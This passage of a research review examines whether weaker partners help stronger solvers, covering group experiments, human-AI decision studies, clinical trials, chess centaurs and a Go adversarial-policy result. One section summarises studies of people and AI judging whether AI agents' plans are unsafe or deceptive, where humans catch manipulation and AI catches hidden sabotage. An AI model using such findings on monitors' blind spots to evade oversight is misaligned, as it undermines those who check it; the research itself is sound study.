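With so few false alarms, anyone who claims to have seen a change is almost certainly right, so the pair can believe whichever partner reports one. Kawachi and Kawachi suggest that pairs might therefore benefit even when one partner is much less sensitive. They didn't test this, but arithmetic supports it. If one person notices 70% of changes and the other only 20%, and their misses are independent, at least one of them will notice 76% of changes. The advantage disappears if the weaker partner reports changes that aren't there.

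### Skill and diversity in room assignment

Two studies used a richer problem, in which people assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and there are rules such as "A and B may not share a room". The easier of two examples has six students, four rooms and two rules, and the harder one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. A solution earns points for how much the students value their rooms and loses points for broken rules.

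The score reliably shows which of two solutions is better, but not whether an even better one exists. Participants could try as many arrangements as they liked within ten minutes.

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, first had 1,200 online workers solve five of these problems alone. They then gave new problems to 828 of these workers. For comparison, 234 worked alone, while the rest worked in groups of three, 196 of which were valid. They also put the solo workers into imaginary groups of three, whose members never met.

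The real groups scored higher than a randomly chosen member of an imaginary group, but slightly lower than the member with the best earlier score. They therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. On complex problems, they earned more points per minute than even the most efficient individual. But the study measured elapsed time, and a group of three uses three person-minutes of work per minute, so this result is more useful for finishing quickly than for reducing labor costs.

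Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, used the same groups to find out what made some of them better than others. They looked at four things:

- The members' average skill, based on their earlier solo scores.
- How much the members differed in skill.
- Social perceptiveness, tested by asking people to read emotions from pictures of eyes.
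- Whether members preferred different methods, such as dealing with conflicts first or giving students their favourite rooms first.

The members' average skill affected a group's score more than all the other factors combined. Its effect was more than twice that of differences in skill and three times that of social perceptiveness. It was also about five times as useful as differences in skill for predicting how a new group would do. Having members with different methods made no significant difference, which is surprising if diversity helps in the way Hong and Page describe.

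Among groups with the same average skill, those with more unequal members scored slightly higher. This isn't good evidence for adding weak members, because a more unequal group can also have a stronger best member. For example, a group with scores of 95, 80 and 65 has the same average as three people who score 80, but its best member scores 95. Replacing the person who scores 65 with another who scores 95 would raise the group's average skill, which mattered most.

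The gaps in this experiment were also small. Individuals and groups got at least 80% of the maximum score in more than 85% of tasks. The best of 100 statistical models explained only 45% of the differences between groups, so luck or factors the researchers hadn't measured accounted for much of a group's success.

### Twenty tasks compared

Results from one task may not apply to another. *The Task Space* compared groups of three or six with the best of an equal number of people working alone, on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty each. The groups' results ranged from about a third of the best individual's result to 60% above it. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best individual on only five.

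Groups did well at unscrambling words and at making words from a set of letters, but poorly at moral dilemmas and at writing advertisements. Making words and writing advertisements both take creativity, but anyone can recognise an English word once somebody has found it, while people can argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is good. Hu, the study's lead author, told Knowledge at Wharton that pooling perspectives on ambiguous problems is "very inefficient and can ultimately lead to conflict".

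Groups again failed to beat the best individual at room assignment, even though it has an exact score, so a checkable answer wasn't always enough. Groups also had no advantage in a perception task with moving dots, so the gains Bahrami and colleagues found for evenly matched pairs may not extend to all visual judgements. The researchers didn't vary the features of the tasks separately, so they can't be sure that checkable answers caused the better results.

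It is easier for a group to beat its best member than to beat people working separately with the same total budget. In a task that asked for ways to categorize foods, groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best person working alone. But three people working alone at that person's level would have had three times as many, before removing duplicates. Talking to each other may therefore not have been a good use of the groups' time.

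None of these comparisons varied the gap in ability within a group. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* gives some indirect evidence from 79 groups with about four members each. The best member scored 51 points on average, and the groups beat their best member by an average of 0.01 points. The gain tended to be smaller when the best member scored higher (correlation −0.4), falling by roughly half a point for each extra point that member scored.

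That pattern suggests that groups have trouble making full use of a very good member, but luck probably explains part of it. If someone's individual score is unusually high by chance, the group's later result looks worse in comparison, even if the group has fully used that person's real ability.

### Letters, numbers and reliable feedback

The best evidence that groups can beat their strongest members comes from a code-breaking puzzle. Each letter from A to J stands for a different digit, and solvers try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. In each trial they propose a sum such as A + B and learn the answer in letters, for example F. They then make a guess, such as A = 1, and the experimenter tells them whether it is correct.

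In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), a study led by Patrick Laughlin, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and asked about more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs only matched two people working separately, according to Scientific American.

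In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) used the same puzzle with a limit of ten trials and looked at differences in mathematical skill. Their 90 students worked alone, in pairs or in threes. The groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, while the best of three individuals needed 8.5. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals.

Wiley and Jensen counted students as skilled if they could solve an algebra problem about two trains. Pairs did better than individuals only if both members were skilled, but groups of three needed only one skilled member. The other two seem to have helped by checking, since only 20% of the groups of three asked for a sum they had already asked for in some form, compared with 60% of individuals. This difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

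This result is limited evidence because only four groups had exactly one skilled member. Skilled students working alone also weren't significantly better at the puzzle than unskilled ones, so the gap in the ability that mattered may have been small. Groups needed fewer trials but more labour, since three people working for 6.7 trials use about twice as much total working time as one person working for ten. That is worthwhile if each trial is an expensive laboratory experiment, but not if trials are cheap.

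Wiley and Jensen also summarise a 2003 experiment by Wiley and Jolly that is closer to the case of a novice helping an expert. It used problems on which knowledge of a subject can lead people to fix on the wrong idea. Pairs with one more knowledgeable and one less knowledgeable member did better than individual success rates would predict. Pairs with two knowledgeable members showed a similar tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant, and pairs with two less knowledgeable members did worse than predicted.

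Wiley and Jensen conclude that experts sometimes need novices to get them out of a rut. That is plausible, but the problems were chosen because knowledge gets in the way of solving them, so the more knowledgeable person isn't necessarily the stronger solver. The result shows that someone who knows less about a subject can help, but it doesn't show that someone who is much worse at the task can.

### Crowds and outsiders

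Large numbers can partly make up for lack of skill, even when nobody can check the answers. *Study finds that diversity can trump ability* (2011) reports an experiment by Krause, James and colleagues in which more than 2,000 visitors to a science museum guessed how many marbles were in a jar. In groups of more than 40 people, the average guess was better than the best quarter of individual guesses. The researchers also found that a group of individually poor performers could beat an equally large group of good ones, and that adding diversity could help more than adding expertise, though the benefit depended on the type of problem.

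Each visitor made one guess, and averaging served as the selector. The result is little evidence about large gaps in ability, because the best quarter of museum visitors aren't experts at estimating marbles and the comparison sets more than 40 guesses against one. Someone who measured the jar and a few marbles might well beat the whole crowd.

Outsiders have had more striking success with problems that experts had failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), by Jeppesen and Lakhani, examines *broadcast search*, in which companies post problems online for anyone to attempt and offer a prize for a solution. The study covered 166 scientific problems and over 12,000 scientists, who were more likely to win when a problem was further from their own field. An earlier paper by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem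 Solving* (2007), reports that outsiders solved about 30% of problems that the companies' own laboratories had not.

The companies could receive many proposals for the same problem and evaluate each one. Nobody measured the gap in ability by giving the outsiders and the companies' scientists the same problems. The outsiders were probably weaker on average in the problem's field, but many were experts in another field, and they chose which problems to attempt. They are more like the partner from another trade in the ring simulations, who has a move that the strong solver lacks, than like novices.

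Broadcast search also looks cheaper than it is, because a company pays only for the winning solution and the unsuccessful entrants work for nothing. If it had to pay all of them, giving its own scientists more time might sometimes be the better choice. But companies posted only problems on which their own scientists, the stronger solvers here, were already stuck.

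## Experiments that pair people with AI

Large gaps in ability are common between people and AI systems, and researchers can measure them by running the AI alone on the same cases. Most of these experiments concern judgement. A person sees a case and an AI system's suggestion, then gives the final answer.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues took their 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They selected these from the 5,126 papers their search found, mainly by requiring that a study measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so there were 370 comparisons in all.

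The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
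| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, the pairs showed augmentation but not synergy. The augmentation figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for synergy.

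In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review is real or fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation tasks. Their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let the AI take over routine parts of the work. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance.

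Splitting the results by who was better alone doesn't show how they change with the size of the gap in ability. It also mixes ability with authority. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements, so the weaker partner was usually an adviser when the person was stronger and the decision-maker when the AI was stronger. The gain of 0.46 is evidence that a weaker adviser can help a stronger decision-maker. The loss of 0.54 shows that a weaker decision-maker tends to make a stronger adviser's answers worse, but it is little evidence about a strong AI that decides for itself after hearing a weaker person's opinion.

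One set of experiments in the analysis used AI advice that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. They were right about photographs of birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

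*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these experiments came before the most capable language models and often used simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which is a hint of improvement.

With newer systems, pairs still do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating follow-up on generative AI from the same research group, found an average *g* of −0.35 for this difference, based on 171 comparisons. It also had 1,955 comparisons between pairs and people alone, so fewer than one in ten also tested the AI alone.

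### People who never learn when the AI is wrong

A person can hardly learn when to trust an AI system without finding out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies and found that only 10 ever told participants the right answers. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

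The average *g* against the better of the two was 0.12 when participants got this feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its suggestions, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help people only if they can find out which ones to believe.

This evidence is weak. Across all studies, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. The ratio was 21 for studies with explanations, but only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback. The plausible range for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the 10 studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

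When the gap is large, learning may also help less than these averages suggest. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That reduces the loss, but synergy also requires people to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. Feedback after every trial was not enough for the human pairs with one noisy display.

### Doctors and stronger language models

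In three randomised trials, doctors worked with language models that, on their own, did better than the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the first, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors test two ways of working with a model, both more structured than the first trial's. The newest trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used difficult kidney cases.

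| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 gives its opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor gives an opinion first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two trials scored the quality of the reasoning, while the third counted how often the right diagnosis was among the top three. None found synergy. But doctors using AI closed anywhere from about a tenth of the gap with the AI, in the first trial, to about four-fifths, in the best version of the second. How people and AI work together seems to matter a great deal, even when the pair does no better than the AI alone.

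Everett and colleagues adapted GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. Their figure for the AI alone, 87%, is based on only 30 answers, and the abstract gives it as 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors with AI was not statistically significant.

Their trial also suggests that a weaker partner can influence the stronger one too early. When the doctor answered first, the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that its analysis wasn't independent and leaned towards what the doctor had written. If so, the pair lost some of the AI's independent opinion before the comparison began.

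### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person who makes the final decision can make two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

In the kidney trial, the bigger problem was that doctors relied on GPT-5 too little. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctors corrected only 85 of these. Wrong advice led them to abandon just one of 69 answers that had been right at first. But the trial's percentages suggest that some of those 69 were cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the figure may overstate how well the doctors resisted wrong advice.

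Over-reliance can be severe too. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to 20–45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People may therefore be less likely to notice the remaining errors of a more accurate AI.

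Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, so both mistakes can be counted. The pairs achieved synergy in the three studies where the clinicians started out slightly more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate, including the knee-scan study.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but by their own counts, clinicians overruled the AI too often. Across those four studies, clinicians wrongly kept their own answer against the AI 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times. They may have overruled the AI so often because they had already committed to an answer.

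Telling people to trust the AI more, or less, mostly exchanges one mistake for the other. The pair improves on the AI only if the person is much more likely to overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions, and the person overrules a share *r* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Right overrulings have to outnumber wrong ones, so the pair beats the AI when

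(1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*, or *w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

For a person and an AI to do better together than the AI alone, the person must be more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the AI is right 70% of the time. The ratio must be above 9 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and above 99 if it is right 99% of the time.

In one of the seven studies, clinicians assessed possible bleeding in endoscopy videos with help from an AI that was right 83% of the time. To match its accuracy, they needed to overrule its wrong answers about five times as often as its right ones. They overruled 49% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, a ratio of about three. They had some ability to recognise the AI's errors, but their final accuracy was 78%, five percentage points below the AI alone.

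### Pooling diagnoses by rule

A fixed rule for combining answers avoids both mistakes, because neither partner sees the other's answer and nobody has to decide whom to believe. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on 2,133 written medical cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses on each case.

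Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received points from every physician or model that had listed it, equal to the physician's or model's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on the list. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using one-fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

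Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician 0.8. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung third, while the physician lists the clot first. Pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 1/3 + 0.8 = 1.13, so the clot moves to the top. If the physician had named a disease that wasn't on the model's list, it would have received 0.8 points and pneumonia would have stayed first. With these weights, the weaker partner changes the top answer only when the stronger one has also listed the alternative.

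Adding one physician improved all five models, though it helped the best model least. Four of the five had done better alone than the average physician. A pool of all five models beat 85% of the physicians, and adding a physician improved that pool too.

Part of the explanation is that the models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. The other part is that wrong diagnoses rarely coincide and reinforce each other, because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders. Two models gave the same wrong answer more often than a model and a physician did, so a physician added more new information than another model would have.

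The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones miss fewer diagnoses. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have favoured interesting cases over common ones. Zöller and colleagues think the gain would be smaller in ordinary practice. They didn't compare the cost of a physician's time with the cost of more computation.

People who make the final decision can sometimes achieve synergy too. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing a language model's decision, and both had the output of a standard planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the language model. The result was statistically very clear across participants, but the experiment used only three sequences of customer demand.

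### Judging the behaviour of AI systems

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI together judge the behaviour of AI systems. The 3,957 questions included some about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, and others about facts and reasoning. At least three of the 416 online raters answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

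The groups were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions only the group was right, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would raise the score to 78.0%. On held-out questions, people also added more correct answers to a model's than a second model did. Perfect selection would score 78% to 79% between the human group and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini, compared with 74.9% between the two models. But the researchers deliberately chose question sets on which a test model scored below 70%, so these figures describe areas where AI is still weak.

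They then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The groups' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. But on the questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. The help improved people's answers on questions the AI got right, but made them repeat its errors on the rest.

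This lowers the accuracy a perfect selector could reach from 78.0% to about 72.4%. With Sonnet's help, the group was right and Sonnet wrong on about 7% of the questions, down from 12.7% without it. Showing several answers didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, raters who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

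Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove that the help caused the change. The models could also search the web when answering some of the factual questions alone but not when assisting, so some of their suggestions were worse. The pattern is still consistent with the trials and with Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping evidence. Shi and colleagues also mention earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

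Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's after both had answered didn't work much better. The researchers tested rules such as "take the answer of whoever is more confident" on 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and adjustments. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

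### What people add as the gap grows

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran a similar test with a wider gap between people and AI. GPT-5-mini beat the majority answer of lay raters by 19 points. The best selection rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, while using the AI's answer on the great majority of questions. A study of this size would detect a true gain that small only about 5% of the time, so the real gain may be zero.

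The table compares this test with three of the others. The last column shows the share of disagreements a selector must settle correctly to match the AI alone.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Only the people right | Only the AI right | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, unassisted groups | 63% | 65% | 13% | 16% | 55% |
| Campagner and colleagues, bleeding study | 73% | 83% | 9% | 20% | 68% |
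| Zöller and colleagues, best model | 51% | 66% | 10% | 25% | 71% |
| Xu and colleagues, majority of raters | 50% | 69% | 9% | 28% | 76% |

For Zöller and colleagues, "right" means that the correct diagnosis was among the five listed, and the figures are calculated from the percentages they report. The tasks and participants differ too much between studies to show an exact trend. But as the AI's lead rises from 3 points to 19, the share of cases where only the people are right falls by less than a third, while the share where only the AI is right nearly doubles. People in these studies still knew things that the AI didn't, but it was hard to pick out the cases where only they were right from the growing number where they were wrong.

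The clinicians in the bleeding study settled 52% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but they needed 68%. The rule for pooling diagnoses had a similar requirement and still produced a gain, partly because a list of five can include both partners' suggestions. Someone then has to find the right diagnosis on the list, which is easier if a medical test can check them.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to where people can help. Xu and colleagues found that on questions about deception, this confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. They also found that people were better at noticing manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues used such patterns to decide whose answer to take. This recovered more of the people's useful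 corrections than using a measure of the model's consistency did, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

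## Chess, Go and forecasting as machines pulled ahead

Most experiments that pair people with AI test one system at one moment, but chess has a much longer record. For more than 20 years, people have competed with the help of *engines*, programs that choose chess moves, while the engines improved from roughly grandmaster level to far beyond it. Nobody designed this record as an experiment, but it shows what human help added as the gap between engines and people widened.

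Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

### The freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine, in 1998. Freestyle chess came later and allows teams of any number of people and engines. Its best-known result is from a 2005 online tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. Without computers, a grandmaster rated 2500 on the same scale would expect to score at least 99% against either of them.

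Kasparov drew a general lesson from this in a 2010 essay, quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Later retellings have changed the story. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* in strategy+business, for example, places the amateurs' win among Kasparov's advanced chess matches of the 1990s.

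The amateurs' win is well documented, but it only weakly supports the lesson drawn from it. Nobody ran their three computers without them or gave the same computers to a grandmaster, and luck matters in a single tournament. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, so the amateurs were an exception. They were also weak only at unaided chess, and may have been among the strongest players there at getting good moves out of several engines, which was the task they faced.

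Other results from 2005 are better evidence that people could improve on an engine. Only one machine reached the quarter-finals without human help, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it. In a correspondence match lasting many months, the German player Arno Nickel won two games and drew one against Hydra, the most powerful chess supercomputer of the time. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never rose above 2128.

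This advantage soon shrank. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that the engine Rybka, playing alone on 32 processors, came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the same series. Rybka's developer, Vasik Rajlich, won the final. In a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine came first and the best team that included a person came third. These placings fit the idea that human help mattered less as the engines improved, but they can't show exactly how much the people contributed, because entrants chose their own partners and hardware.

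### Correspondence chess and the rise of the draw

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between teams of one person and one or more computers.

The table shows how often games ended in a win rather than a draw in five ICCF World Championship finals. It leaves out defaults, forfeits and games that ended because a player died. The figures for the first two finals come from counting the results in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

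| Final | Began | Games counted | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 133 | 32 (24%) |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 (10%) |
| 32nd | 2020 | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 | 0 |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 so far | 0 |

The figure for the 32nd final comes from The Spectator. Jon Edwards of the United States won that final with two wins and 14 draws. One win seems to have come from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other was against a player who apparently forfeited nearly all his games.

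The 33rd final had only ten wins, all because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who gained those points drew all their other games and shared the title. In the 34th final, the 54% of games finished by August 2026 were all drawn (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Ratings also became a poor guide to results, since a weaker player can draw most games when everyone has a strong engine. In the 29th final, the lowest-rated player had 2358 points and faced opponents who averaged about 2580. The usual Elo formula predicts that he would score about 3.5 out of 16, but he scored 6.5, with 13 draws and three losses.

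People might still add something even when every game is drawn. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough. Once engines alone reach that level, a person might find slightly better moves without ever turning a draw into a win. Both sides also have human help, so any benefit that the two players share cancels out. There were no wins in the 183 games counted from the last two finals, so one player's extra contribution is unlikely to decide more than about 1.6% of games.

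The players have changed too. The 34th final has only 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. Some of those who stayed away might have been good at winning such games, although wins seem to have been getting rarer before then, judging by the 24th and 29th finals.

One way around the ceiling is to score draws differently. Nickel (2025) says in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn. In November 2025 he started a trial tournament with 13 players and 78 games, using a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win is worth five points. A draw normally gives each side two, but a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three and the opponent gets one. If the same people keep earning the extra point with similar engines, that would suggest they add something, but what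 they add might be skill at collecting material, which isn't always the same as playing better chess.

### What the champion says people still add

In American Chess Magazine's *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards says he contributed to his title and denies that the best computers simply prevailed. He says his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were his own ideas, which he then checked by computer. He thinks engines still fall short at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

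Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes three games. In one, the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but let the defender set up a blockade and draw the endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a won endgame, too far ahead for the engines to find. In another game, from 2017, he prepared a move that seemed at first to lose a piece, but deeper analysis showed that it won. Both are good examples of a weaker solver proposing a move that the stronger one had missed and could then check. But both games predate the current generation of engines, which use neural networks.

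The third game is from the world final that began in 2020. Edwards planned to force his opponent to advance a pawn three times, after which White's rooks would break through. It took him until move 71 to get the first advance. He thought he could force the next one, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

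The engines may have been unable to find this plan, but it did not win the game, and nobody had an engine play the same position alone for comparison. Edwards writes that such manoeuvres may be the main hope left for human players.

Little controlled research addresses this question. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of 84 recent chess studies evaluated synergy between people and AI. They argue that once an engine is far better at choosing moves, a person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. They also describe a study in which four leading grandmasters improved after learning ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. That is augmentation of people by a machine, and it doesn't show whether the grandmasters could have helped AlphaZero.

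### Can a manager tell when the weaker player is right?

A simulation can hold the players fixed and vary the gap in strength, which tournaments can't do. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built chess teams from two programs. Maia learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900. Leela learned only by playing against itself. Both chose their moves without looking ahead, so Leela played below its full strength.

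When Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a *manager* chose between their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, another engine, starting from 500 opening positions and playing each with both colours.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three main kinds of manager:

- An *expert*, which was a stronger version of Stockfish that rated the two moves and picked the better one.
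- A *trained manager*, a neural network that saw the position but not the proposed moves. To train it, the researchers played out each disagreement both ways, with the current manager making later choices, and used the results as feedback.
- An *oracle*, which knew how the opponent would reply. It played out the game after each move, with the better team member continuing alone, and picked the move that led to the better result.

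They began with a team whose members were about equally strong. A score of 1 would mean winning every game.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with the expert looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| Team with the expert at its best setting | 0.50 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.80 |
| Expert playing by itself at its deepest setting | 0.94 |

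All three managers achieved synergy. The trained manager did better than the expert, although it had far less chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this was because of the expert's "curse of knowledge". The expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a brilliant move that Maia and Leela couldn't follow up.

The last row shows why synergy between the two members isn't always enough. The expert would have done far better by ignoring both and playing its own moves, so there is little reason to use such an expert as a manager.

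The researchers then kept Maia the same, replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, and strengthened the opponents to match. The expert and the trained manager still achieved synergy at the smallest of these gaps, but neither did at the two larger ones. The oracle continued to find large gains, mostly by using Maia's moves sparingly. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a much weaker player still has a few very valuable moves to offer, but that these are hard to find because they are so rare.

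The oracle's results probably exaggerate how much Maia has to offer. Suppose two moves each give a 50% chance of winning, and their results are independent. An oracle that sees both results in advance will win 75% of the time, even though no ordinary player could know which move to choose. Some of the oracle's gain may therefore come from having a second try at each disagreement. One could test this by having the same oracle manage Leela paired with random legal moves, or with another engine of equal strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared different managers rather than different partners, so their experiment can't separate Maia's good ideas from this effect. The ordinary managers' failure at large gaps in strength is firmer evidence than the oracle's gain.

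They also looked for simple rules about when to trust Maia. In the early 1980s, researchers had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially with pawns. No such feature distinguished the positions where the trained manager chose Maia from those where it chose Leela. A network that combined many features still achieved some synergy, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same player every time. People may therefore be unable to spot an engine's mistakes with a rule of thumb.

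The trained manager had learned some chess, since it attended more to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a hint that a human manager also needs some knowledge of the game. This qualifies an earlier study of freestyle players by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who found no link between how well people did in ordinary tournaments and how well they did with engines. Those players had chosen to enter freestyle events, so the study can't show how a complete beginner would do.

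### A team of AlphaZeros

DeepMind had tested a related idea using only machine players. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a team of AlphaZero players trained to play differently. They preferred different openings and pawn structures, and castled at different times. Choosing a player to suit the position gave the team a higher Elo rating than the ordinary AlphaZero. The team also solved more chess puzzles, and larger teams solved still more.

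Without having trained on them, some members of the team solved "Penrose positions", which people can work out but engines tend to misjudge. The ordinary AlphaZero and other members of the team could not. This is good evidence that strong solvers fail on some problems that a different partner can solve. But the partners were other versions of AlphaZero, so the study is about variety among strong players and provides little evidence about what a much weaker one could add.

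### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go provides the most extreme example of a weak agent beating a strong one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports on programs trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but they lose to human amateurs.

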